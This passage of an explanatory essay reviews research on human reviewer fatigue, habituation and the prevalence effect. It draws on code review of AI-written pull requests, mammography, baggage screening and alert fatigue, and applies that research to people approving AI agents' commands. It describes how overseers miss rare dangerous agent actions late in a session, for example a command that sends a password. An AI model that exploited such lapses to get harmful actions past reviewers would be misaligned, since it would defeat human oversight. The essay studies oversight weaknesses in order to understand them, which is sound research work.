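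But "start" and "end" refer to a worker's whole time on the task, which often lasted weeks. The last tenth of someone's tasks may include the first minutes of one sitting and the third hour of another. If accuracy fell by five points in every sitting and recovered overnight, the start and end figures would both be a little lower, and comparing them would not reveal the decline. The study is therefore good evidence that long familiarity with a task need not ruin accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the effect of time on task.

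The accuracy score also did not reflect that image descriptions became more repetitive. The share of word pairs that were unique within two consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. By the researchers' measure, about 7% of the people describing images wrote phrases so general that they fitted almost any picture, and those descriptions counted as correct.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) tested for shortcuts among crowd workers who wrote questions about passages of text. The number of passages a worker had already done had almost no correlation (between −0.09 and 0.02) with five signs of shortcuts, such as copying or spending little time. These are averages across workers, so some could have become lazier while others became more careful.

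### When the weaker workers leave

Crowd workers can stop whenever they like, which may hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose 50 workers start at 95% accuracy and another 50 at 85%, for an average of 90%. Everyone's accuracy then falls by three percentage points, but 40 of the less accurate workers leave. The remaining workers average 90.3%, slightly higher than the average at the start.

A second experiment by Hata and colleagues shows that such departures happen on a large scale. They gave 1,134 workers image descriptions to verify, 58 at a time, and planted three items with known answers in each batch. A typical planted error was the phrase "a very tall sailboat" attached to a picture of a woman in a white dress. Some workers had to get 96% of recent planted items right to be sure of acceptance, others only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers did not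 adjust their effort to the standard. Instead, 200 of the 267 who faced the 96% standard and could see their own score stopped once they fell below it.

The nine-million-label analysis avoids the problem in the example because it follows the same people from start to finish. But it includes only the 177 of 3,913 checkers who kept going, and each of them chose when to stop. If they logged off when they felt tired, the data would not show how accurate they are when tired. A moderator with a quota and an eight-hour shift can't stop whenever they feel tired, so the crowd workers' stable accuracy is weak evidence about moderators. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, selection may instead have exaggerated the decline.

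*Social Turing Tests* (2012) measured how accuracy changed over a session in which people judged whether social network profiles were real or fake. Everyone got faster, but the experts stayed as accurate as before while the paid crowd workers tended to get worse. Breast screening experts and Anthropic's testers differed in the same way. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the crowd workers missed more fake profiles or judged more real profiles to be fake.

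### People who rate AI outputs

AI developers often ask people which of two responses is better, then use the choices to train or compare models. Few measure whether those choices get worse over a session. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) offers weak evidence that they do. Its 15 annotators each used one of three rating methods, and it reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when they picked the better response, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and 0.03 when they used the method the paper proposes. If quality means the share of correct labels, a fall of 0.08 per hour would take an annotator from 90% to 26% in eight hours, which is hard to believe. With five people per method, one careless annotator could also produce the difference between methods.

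Other teams try to prevent fatigue without measuring it. For *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, annotators made 200 comparisons in random order and took breaks when they wanted. The researchers drew a new order for each group of annotators, not for each person. If everyone in a group gets the same order, they all reach the same comparisons last, and a majority vote will not cancel out the errors they make because they are tired.

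Ratings of this kind are noisy even without fatigue. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A study would need roughly 560 repeated comparisons from each half of a session to detect a fall in this consistency from 68% in the first half to 60% in the second.

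## How much code can a person review before defects slip through?

Unlike moderators and data labellers, programmers have a widely repeated limit on how much to review: no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. This advice comes from a 2006 study at the network equipment maker Cisco by Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software.

### The Cisco study

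Over ten months, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it was added to the shared code. According to Smart Bear's summary on CM Crossroads, they covered 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines per review. Smart Bear's own tool recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects reviewers logged.

Smart Bear judged the reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines of code. Density fell steeply once a change exceeded 200 lines, so the company called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. On a personal blog, Conley quotes the full study's finding that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average at uncovering defects, and that density was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour.

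The time limit has the weakest basis of the three. In the summary, Smart Bear derives it from the other two limits, because reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. The company adds that performance is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, and takes the match with its own limit as a sign that the study is credible. Conley describes a stark drop in effectiveness after about an hour, but the summary does not report how many defects reviewers found in each part of a session.

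Smart Bear also promises in a white paper that reviewers who follow the advice will find 70% to 90% of the defects. To calculate that share, the company would have to know how many defects the reviewers missed, and the summary does not list missed defects in the data the company recorded.

### Defects found and defects missed

Defect density depends on both how many defects the code contained and how many the reviewer caught. Large changes often include moved files, renamed variables or tool-generated code, which add lines but few mistakes. A review with a lower defect density can therefore be the better one.

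| | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, all new code | 200 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50% |
| Large change, mostly renamed files | 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 80% |

Smart Bear ran into this problem in its own data. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The notes could have made reviewers less careful, or the authors could have noticed and fixed their mistakes while writing them. The company examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had fixed their mistakes. It therefore took low defect density as a sign of better code in annotated changes, but as a sign of missed defects in large ones. Its summary doesn't describe a similar check of the large changes.

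The link between reading speed and defects found per line is also ambiguous. Smart Bear reports that reviewers found around 15 defects an hour, and more only when the change was under 150 lines. At a constant 15 an hour, someone reading 200 lines an hour finds 75 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. Fast readers may be missing more defects, or each defect may take about four minutes to understand and write up, in which case reviewers go faster through clean code because they have little to write.

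In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews and found that 75% made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the software visibly did. A reviewer who stopped commenting on confusing variable names halfway through a session would therefore log far fewer defects from then on, even if they still caught as many serious bugs.

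### Slower reading, with better controls

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) is a stronger study of reading speed. It uses records from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their time and their defects at every stage of writing a program. Because the logs include defects found later, in testing, researchers can estimate what share a review caught. Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Speed still made a significant difference after they allowed for other features of the process and for the developer's ability, which might affect both reading speed and the number of mistakes.

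At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects when reviewing their code and nearly two-thirds when reviewing their designs. The rate for code is well below Smart Bear's 70% to 90%, even though the developers reviewed at half the speed. The developers' rates are also probably overestimates, since nobody can log a defect that both the review and the tests missed.

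However, the developers were checking their own work. Unlike a person reading an agent's pull request, they knew what each line was for, but they were also likely to repeat their own misunderstandings. Kemerer and Paulk did not assign reading speeds, so some reviews may have taken longer because they turned up more defects. Reading speed is also different from time on task, since someone who reads too fast misses defects from the first minute.

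### Does the last file get less attention?

Research on file order comes closest to measuring decline within a single review. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. The pattern remained after they accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests, since test files attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

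Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, so the team also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files with two planted errors. One error kept some customers from getting a discount promised in the documentation, and the other, a missing instruction, doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. For about half the participants, the discount bug was in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the order was reversed for the rest. The participants did not know in advance that the change contained planted errors.

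| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the discount bug but not for the shipping bug. Fregnan and colleagues therefore claim an effect only for the discount bug, but the two results do not conflict, because the sample was too small to show that position mattered more for one bug than for the other. Each participant also had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the two positions can be compared directly. Thirty-four people found only the bug in the first file, and 16 found only the bug in the last. If position made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

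This is better evidence than the Cisco study's, because the researchers knew about every planted error and randomly assigned which bug each reviewer saw first. The whole change was at most 315 lines long, within Smart Bear's limit, so people can evidently neglect the end of a review even when it follows the standard advice.

Participants seem to have spent less time on the last file, which was on screen for an average of 6.1 minutes, 29% less than the 8.6 minutes for the first. They also found 30% fewer bugs there. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, since people might leave the first file open while they work out what the change is for. But they suggest that participants missed more bugs because they spent less time reading the last file, not because they had become worse at reading. If so, reviewers could avoid the loss without a rest by starting some reviews from the bottom of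 the list. Total review time did not predict whether a participant found either bug. Since all participants read the same code, this is some evidence against a simple rule that slower is better, although the researchers had already excluded people who left no remarks and finished in under ten minutes.

On real projects the effect looks much smaller. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests, looking at files that developers changed again soon afterwards. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. The correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.02.

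Several features of the data could hide a larger effect or create a false one. Only a pull request with at least 30 files has a 30th file, so the comparison mixes the effect of a file's position with that of the pull request's size. A later fix may address a bug that was in the file before the reviewed change. Reviewers also don't always read files in the listed order, so they may read the last file first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examines which orders they follow, and Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.6% depart from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest edits.

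Size had a clearer effect on comments. Each extra file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, so ten extra files cut the odds by about 60%. The share of files with a later bug fix was lower in pull requests with ten files (35%) than in those with two or three (above 60%) or more than 20 (above 59%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Alternatively, developers may make many small changes to code that is already faulty. The number of comments is a poor guide to what reviewers caught, since files that received comments were slightly more likely to need a fix later, perhaps because difficult code gets more comments and has more bugs.

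### How much AI-written code arrives, and who reads it?

GitHub has reported that agents open more than 17 million pull requests a month. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) dates the figure to June 2026, while the podcast AI & I, in an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, dates it to March. GitHub sells a coding agent and an AI code review tool, which it promotes in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and it gains from the impression that people cannot keep up. Academic data confirm rapid growth, but not that total. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, the share of commits (saved sets of edits) with signs of AI authorship, excluding commits by conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

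AI-written changes tend to be larger, and teams merge them into the shared code sooner. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects, most of them small. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of 2,860 projects that use agents, followed until February 2026. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on popular projects up to July 2025.

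| | AI-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines of Java changed | 93 | 52 | *Testing with Coding Agents* |
| Median time until merged | 0.6 hours | 9.7 hours | *Testing with Coding Agents* |
| Median time until merged, early 2026 | 2–3 hours | About 8 hours | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Merged with no human review, February 2026 | About 12% | About 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |
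| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| At least one human reviewer, same projects, 2025 | 30% | 31% | Calculated from Duma and colleagues |

In mid-2025, early in the period that Agarwal and colleagues studied, teams merged more than half of AI-written changes without any human review, and the median change waited only about 20 minutes. Since then, the share merged without review has fallen to the same level as for human-written changes, and the waits have grown longer.

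AI-written and human-written changes can have a human reviewer about equally often and still receive different scrutiny. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Review rates in AIDev also vary widely depending on which projects and kinds of activity researchers count. The share of AI-written changes with no recorded review was 61% across all its popular projects, but 29% in the projects that also supplied human-written changes for comparison. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% of AI-written changes drew a review or comment from another account, but only 24.2% received a formal review.

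It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer when an agent writes the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40% of AI-written changes, the only person in the discussion was the listed author, usually the developer who had launched the agent. The figure for human-written changes was 22%. That developer provides a second check if the agent is considered the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is considered a tool.

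Studies also disagree about how much discussion AI-written code receives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that four of the five agents it covers attract more comments than people do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Part of the disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues may come from AI reviewers, whose comments a simple count would include. In the comparison by Duma and colleagues, AI reviewers wrote 72% of the review comments on AI-written changes.

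Industry reports state that 80% of pull requests receive no human comment when AI review is switched on. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compares this claim with data from 3,109 pull requests, where teams merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Merge rates can't confirm or refute the 80% figure, but these suggest that AI review is not yet an equal substitute for human review.

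None of these datasets records how long anyone spent reading. The time until a merge includes time the change spent waiting and leaves out any reading the developer did before opening the pull request. At 300 lines an hour, a 93-line change takes about 19 minutes to read, so even a merge after 0.6 hours (36 minutes) leaves enough time for a proper review, though it doesn't show that one took place.

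### The same reviewers over several months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from a pull request's opening to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. When the researchers divided the reviews into ten stages of experience, comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first stage to the last.

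The researchers attribute the rise in approvals of agent-written code mainly to habituation, and some of the evidence supports this. The changes did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Their main argument is that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve a change without commenting, so better code would produce the same pattern. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality or missed defects.

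A follow-up on the same data makes neglect look a little less likely. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers gained experience. They found no steady decline in word variety, references to specific code or requests for action, and the average comment stayed at about 18 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as informative as before.

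These results and the growing share of AI-written changes that people review can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Teams may have stopped merging agents' work without reading it, while their regular reviewers became more willing to approve it. The data do not show how long a reviewer had been working that day, so we cannot link either trend to time on task.

### A reviewer who receives 2,400 lines a day

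Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and 2,400 lines arrive each day, about 26 changes of the median AI-written size. Reading them all takes eight hours, or six 80-minute sittings of 400 lines each. At the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk studied, it would take 12 hours. Most reviewers also have other work, and if this one has three hours a day for reviewing, they can carefully read only 900 of the 2,400 lines.

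| What gives way | Lines read per day | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work | 2,400 in 8 hours | 300 an hour | No time to write code or attend meetings |
| Care | 2,400 in 3 hours | 800 an hour | Every change gets a quick look |
| Coverage | 900 in 3 hours | 300 an hour | The reviewer approves 1,500 lines unread |
| Waiting time | 900 in 3 hours | 300 an hour | The backlog grows by 1,500 lines a day |

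After a five-day week, the backlog in the last row would be 7,500 lines, or another 25 hours of reading. Some projects avoid this by restricting what enters the queue. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically close pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* Other projects have turned off pull requests altogether, so new samples like the one Agarwal and Duma analysed won't include them.

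Suppose the reviewer catches half of the defects in code read at 300 lines an hour, and defects are spread evenly. Someone who reads 900 of the day's 2,400 lines at that speed and approves the rest unread catches 900 ÷ 2,400 × 50%, or 19%, of the defects. Skimming all 2,400 lines in the same time also catches 19% if the number of defects found per hour stays constant, as Smart Bear's figure of about 15 an hour would imply. In both cases the catch rate falls from 50% to 19% even though the reviewer stays equally alert throughout.

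The records of such a team would show more lines approved per hour and fewer comments per line, or longer waits if the reviewer let the queue grow. Tired reviewers could produce the same patterns. Even a log of someone reading 300 lines an hour in the morning and 800 in the afternoon would not establish that the reviewer was tired, because they may be clearing the queue before going home, or the afternoon's changes may be mostly simple tests.

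To separate fatigue from overload, a team would have to keep the workload the same and plant errors early or late at random. Fregnan and colleagues did something close to this within one short review. The same design would work over a three-hour session, with the team spreading the errors across many pull requests and recording how long each file was open.

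## Is the cause the time, the number of items or the rarity of errors?

Planting errors at random points would show whether a code reviewer misses more of them late in a session, but not why. By the third hour the reviewer has also read many files, nearly all of them without errors. Visual search experiments can separate the effect of rarity from the effects of time and number of items, because the researcher decides how often a target appears.

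### Rare targets in a luggage search

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so nobody missed a tool because it had vanished, as could happen with the targets in Mackworth's clock test.

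Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 pictures in about 80 minutes. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The false alarms, d′ and c in the table are for the participants without that key.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | False alarms | d′ | c | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
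| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Half of the participants saw the rare tools at the end of the session and half at the beginning, and the order made no systematic difference. Tiredness therefore can't explain why misses tripled. Participants were still as able to tell whether a tool was present, but they required much stronger evidence before reporting one.

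Results with the correction key suggest a simpler cause for many of the misses: people saw the tool but had already pressed "no". People who had the key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, then corrected enough answers to bring the figure down to 10%. A developer who approves a command and notices the word "delete" a moment later has made the same kind of mistake, but the command may already have run.

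Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of misses. They doubted that it matters much in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of less than three. But accidental key presses probably don't explain all the misses, because miss rates stayed fairly high when Wolfe's team penalised people for answering too fast.

### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

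*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the prevalence effect with the multiple-decision model. In this model, the searcher looks at objects one at a time and decides whether each is suspicious enough to report. The urge to stop grows during the search, and once it passes a "quitting threshold" the searcher answers that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting an object and also give up sooner.

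In their data, the decision threshold and the time people took to answer "nothing there" both varied with prevalence, but discrimination and the time people took to report a target did not. A single threshold for the whole picture could not explain this pattern. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in eye-tracking studies, people look at fewer objects per picture when targets are rare, which supports the idea that they stop searching early. The equivalent in a pull request would be to approve doubtful lines and leave some files unread.

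Demanding more evidence of rare things is often sensible. If a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, signal detection theory puts the best threshold at

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(good items ÷ bad items) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 99 good items for every bad one, equal costs and a d′ of 2, c is ln(99) ÷ 2, or 2.3. The table applies the formula to a reviewer whose d′ is 2 throughout.

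| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false rejection | Best c | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 0 | 84% | 16% |

Reviewers don't actually do this calculation as they work, but it shows how much the rarity of errors can change a reasonable person's decisions, even when their eyesight and alertness stay the same. It also shows that high stakes can cancel this effect, provided the reviewer feels them.

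Rarity doesn't always make people stricter about what they flag. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues reported that as threatening faces became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones threatening. People may become stricter when feedback shows them their mistakes and looser when they get none. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still saw misses rise. Reviewers of AI proposals get little feedback, so it is hard to predict whether they will become stricter or looser about borderline proposals.

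Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply the multiple-decision model to time on task in breast screening, but cancer is as rare at the 200th case as at the second, so rarity alone can't move the threshold during a session. Seeing a run of healthy women might move it. When 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a stretch of 50 cases contains none about 60% of the time. If that is the mechanism, the number of items matters because errors are rare, and it is partly a mistake to choose between the two causes. It would still be odd for experts who have known for years how rare cancer is to have to relearn it after every break.

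### Radiologists and airport screeners

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the prevalence effect outside the laboratory. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists, spread over nine months so that the prevalence of cancer stayed at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single sitting of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

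If time on task were the main influence, the three-hour sitting should have been the worse of the two conditions. The comparison has other weaknesses. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which is plausible but not certain. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists in the clinic may have been worse at telling healthy from diseased patients, as well as using a stricter threshold. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues had found no effect of prevalence on this ability, although a re-analysis of the radiologists' confidence ratings did fit a shift in threshold.

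Newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Growing fatigue would have lowered detection in the later sets, though practice may have contributed to the improvement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports laboratory tests of seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of common targets, combined with feedback, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

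The rarity of each kind of threat seems to matter as well as the rarity of threats in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a luggage-screening game that covered 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a developer who often refuses an agent's clumsy edits may be poorly prepared for a rare command that sends a password to a stranger.

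### The same warning again

Habituation requires only repetition, not rare errors or a tired reviewer. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings much less often by the end. The decline was considerably smaller in the group whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both groups had the same time to learn that warnings seldom lead to harm, so that lesson can't explain the difference between them, which is probably due to familiarity with how a warning looks. The decline took weeks, however, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what happens over fifty prompts in one session.

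Doctors' record systems provide far more data. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccination, and 326,000 drug warnings, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians routinely dismiss most alerts, so accepting one resembles stopping a bad proposal, in that both depart from the usual response. The researchers compared two explanations for the dismissals, that clinicians are overloaded and that their response to alerts wears off with exposure.

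| What increased | Change in the share of reminders accepted |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient within a year | 10% lower |
| Visits per year | No clear change |
| Months since a new reminder appeared | No consistent fall |

Total workload therefore mattered less than how many reminders arrived together and how many of them were repeats. But visits per year is a poor measure of time on task because it doesn't show how long a clinician had been working when a reminder appeared. Clinicians may also have been right to dismiss repeats. Those who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. The clinicians who kept dismissing a reminder may have stopped reading it, or the patient may still not have wanted the vaccination.

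The evidence against a gradual decline in acceptance is fairly thin, because only six new reminders ran long enough to follow. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and by late in the season many patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response to a clinical trial recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation would cause such a fall, but the doctors may also have run out of suitable patients.

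Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate even if people are no more attentive. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading any alert more carefully.

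### Is deciding itself exhausting?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up mental effort and so makes later decisions worse. The most famous evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each sitting, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Medical papers such as *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* still cite the study as a demonstration of the effect.

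The fall would be strong evidence if the cases had been heard in random order, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that they were not. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom win parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals even without being tired. Fatigue may well have a smaller effect, but it is hard to accept that it alone caused a fall from 65% to nearly zero.

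Researchers have also interpreted very different patterns as decision fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day and others in which they recommended fewer operations. When an increase and a decrease both count as support, a researcher who looks through enough data will usually find some. The team therefore fixed its predictions and methods before it obtained the data.

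The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-step scale. Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside colleagues who had just arrived, and calls reached them in roughly random order. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. If making decisions is exhausting, the morning nurses should have relied more often on their usual rating for each type of complaint and given higher ratings to be safe.

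Neither happened to any meaningful extent. The morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 of a step higher, with a plausible range from zero to about 0.15, and their use of habitual ratings was nearly the same. Ratings before and after breaks also did not support the theory. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. But the people who call at those times differ, and many clinics are closed by midnight, so a cruder analysis of the same calls would have produced a false finding of decision fatigue.

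The full data set was large, but the main tests used only about 13,000 calls, from overlapping shifts and busy periods around breaks. Andersson and colleagues also didn't know which ratings were right, so the study doesn't measure a catch rate. A tired nurse who overrates some patients and underrates others could have the same average as a rested one. The study is still good evidence that six hours of hard decisions need not push people towards a default, which is the change one would fear in somebody approving an agent's commands.

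### A second or so per case

Some reviewers have no time to read the cases they decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to compare claims with a list of accepted diagnoses and flag those that didn't match. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

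At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Nobody can open a patient's file and check it that quickly, so the doctors could hardly have caught a wrong denial even at the start of the day. The average is evidence that they rushed, but it covers two months, so it doesn't show whether the last claim of the day got less attention than the first. Rest breaks would make little sense when the employer's process doesn't require doctors to look at the files.

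A fast pace can also cause a decline in performance that would not otherwise occur. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport. The screeners' performance fell over time when bags arrived at a high rate, but showed little sign of falling at a low or medium rate.

### Why the agent's commands and the mammograms gave different results

Anthropic's testers caught about 70% fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts, while the English experts found about 9% fewer cancers over the course of 200 cases, a drop that could be due to chance. The two jobs differ in at least six ways.

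| | Testers approving commands | Experts reading mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | One per session | About 1 in 100 |
| Previous experience of bad items | Perhaps none in the study | About 50 women with cancer a year |
| Expertise | Paid testers of unclear skill | Qualified, with an annual test |
| Result of a miss | None, in a test environment | A cancer goes untreated for longer |
| Place of review in the work | Interrupts a coding task | Is the job |
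| Look of the items | The same kind of prompt each time | A different image each time |

Prevalence is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because one dangerous command after fifty harmless ones is a prevalence of about 2%, which is higher than that of cancer in screening. A screening expert who reads 5,000 cases a year expects some cancers and later hears about some of the misses, whereas the testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. This difference in expectation could explain why the testers caught so few from the start, and a growing run of harmless prompts would then have lowered their suspicion further.

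The same rise in threshold also removes a larger share of catches when the catch rate starts low. In the English data, the threshold, c, rose by about 0.2 over 200 cases, which reduced the experts' catches by about a tenth. With unchanged discrimination, the same rise would have lowered the testers' catch rate from 17% to 12%, a loss of more than a quarter. A fall to 5% would have required a rise of 0.7. The different starting points therefore explain some of the contrast between the two studies, but a large part remains. Some of that may come from differences between the people who reached the fiftieth prompt and those who didn't.

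Pace does not distinguish the two groups well, because both could take as long as they liked. Expertise probably matters less for recognising danger, since the commands were clearly dangerous, than for staying accurate at a faster pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a medical image contains something abnormal. They can use this first impression to decide where to look, so a shorter search reduces their accuracy less. They also still spent 55 seconds on the 200th case. A person who presses a key without reading the prompt has no comparable protection.

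The most plausible explanation for the remaining gap is that the testers had a goal besides reviewing, whereas a screening expert's goal is to look at the image. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported something similar about alerts that appear when they open a patient's record. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". They quickly dismissed alerts that got in the way.

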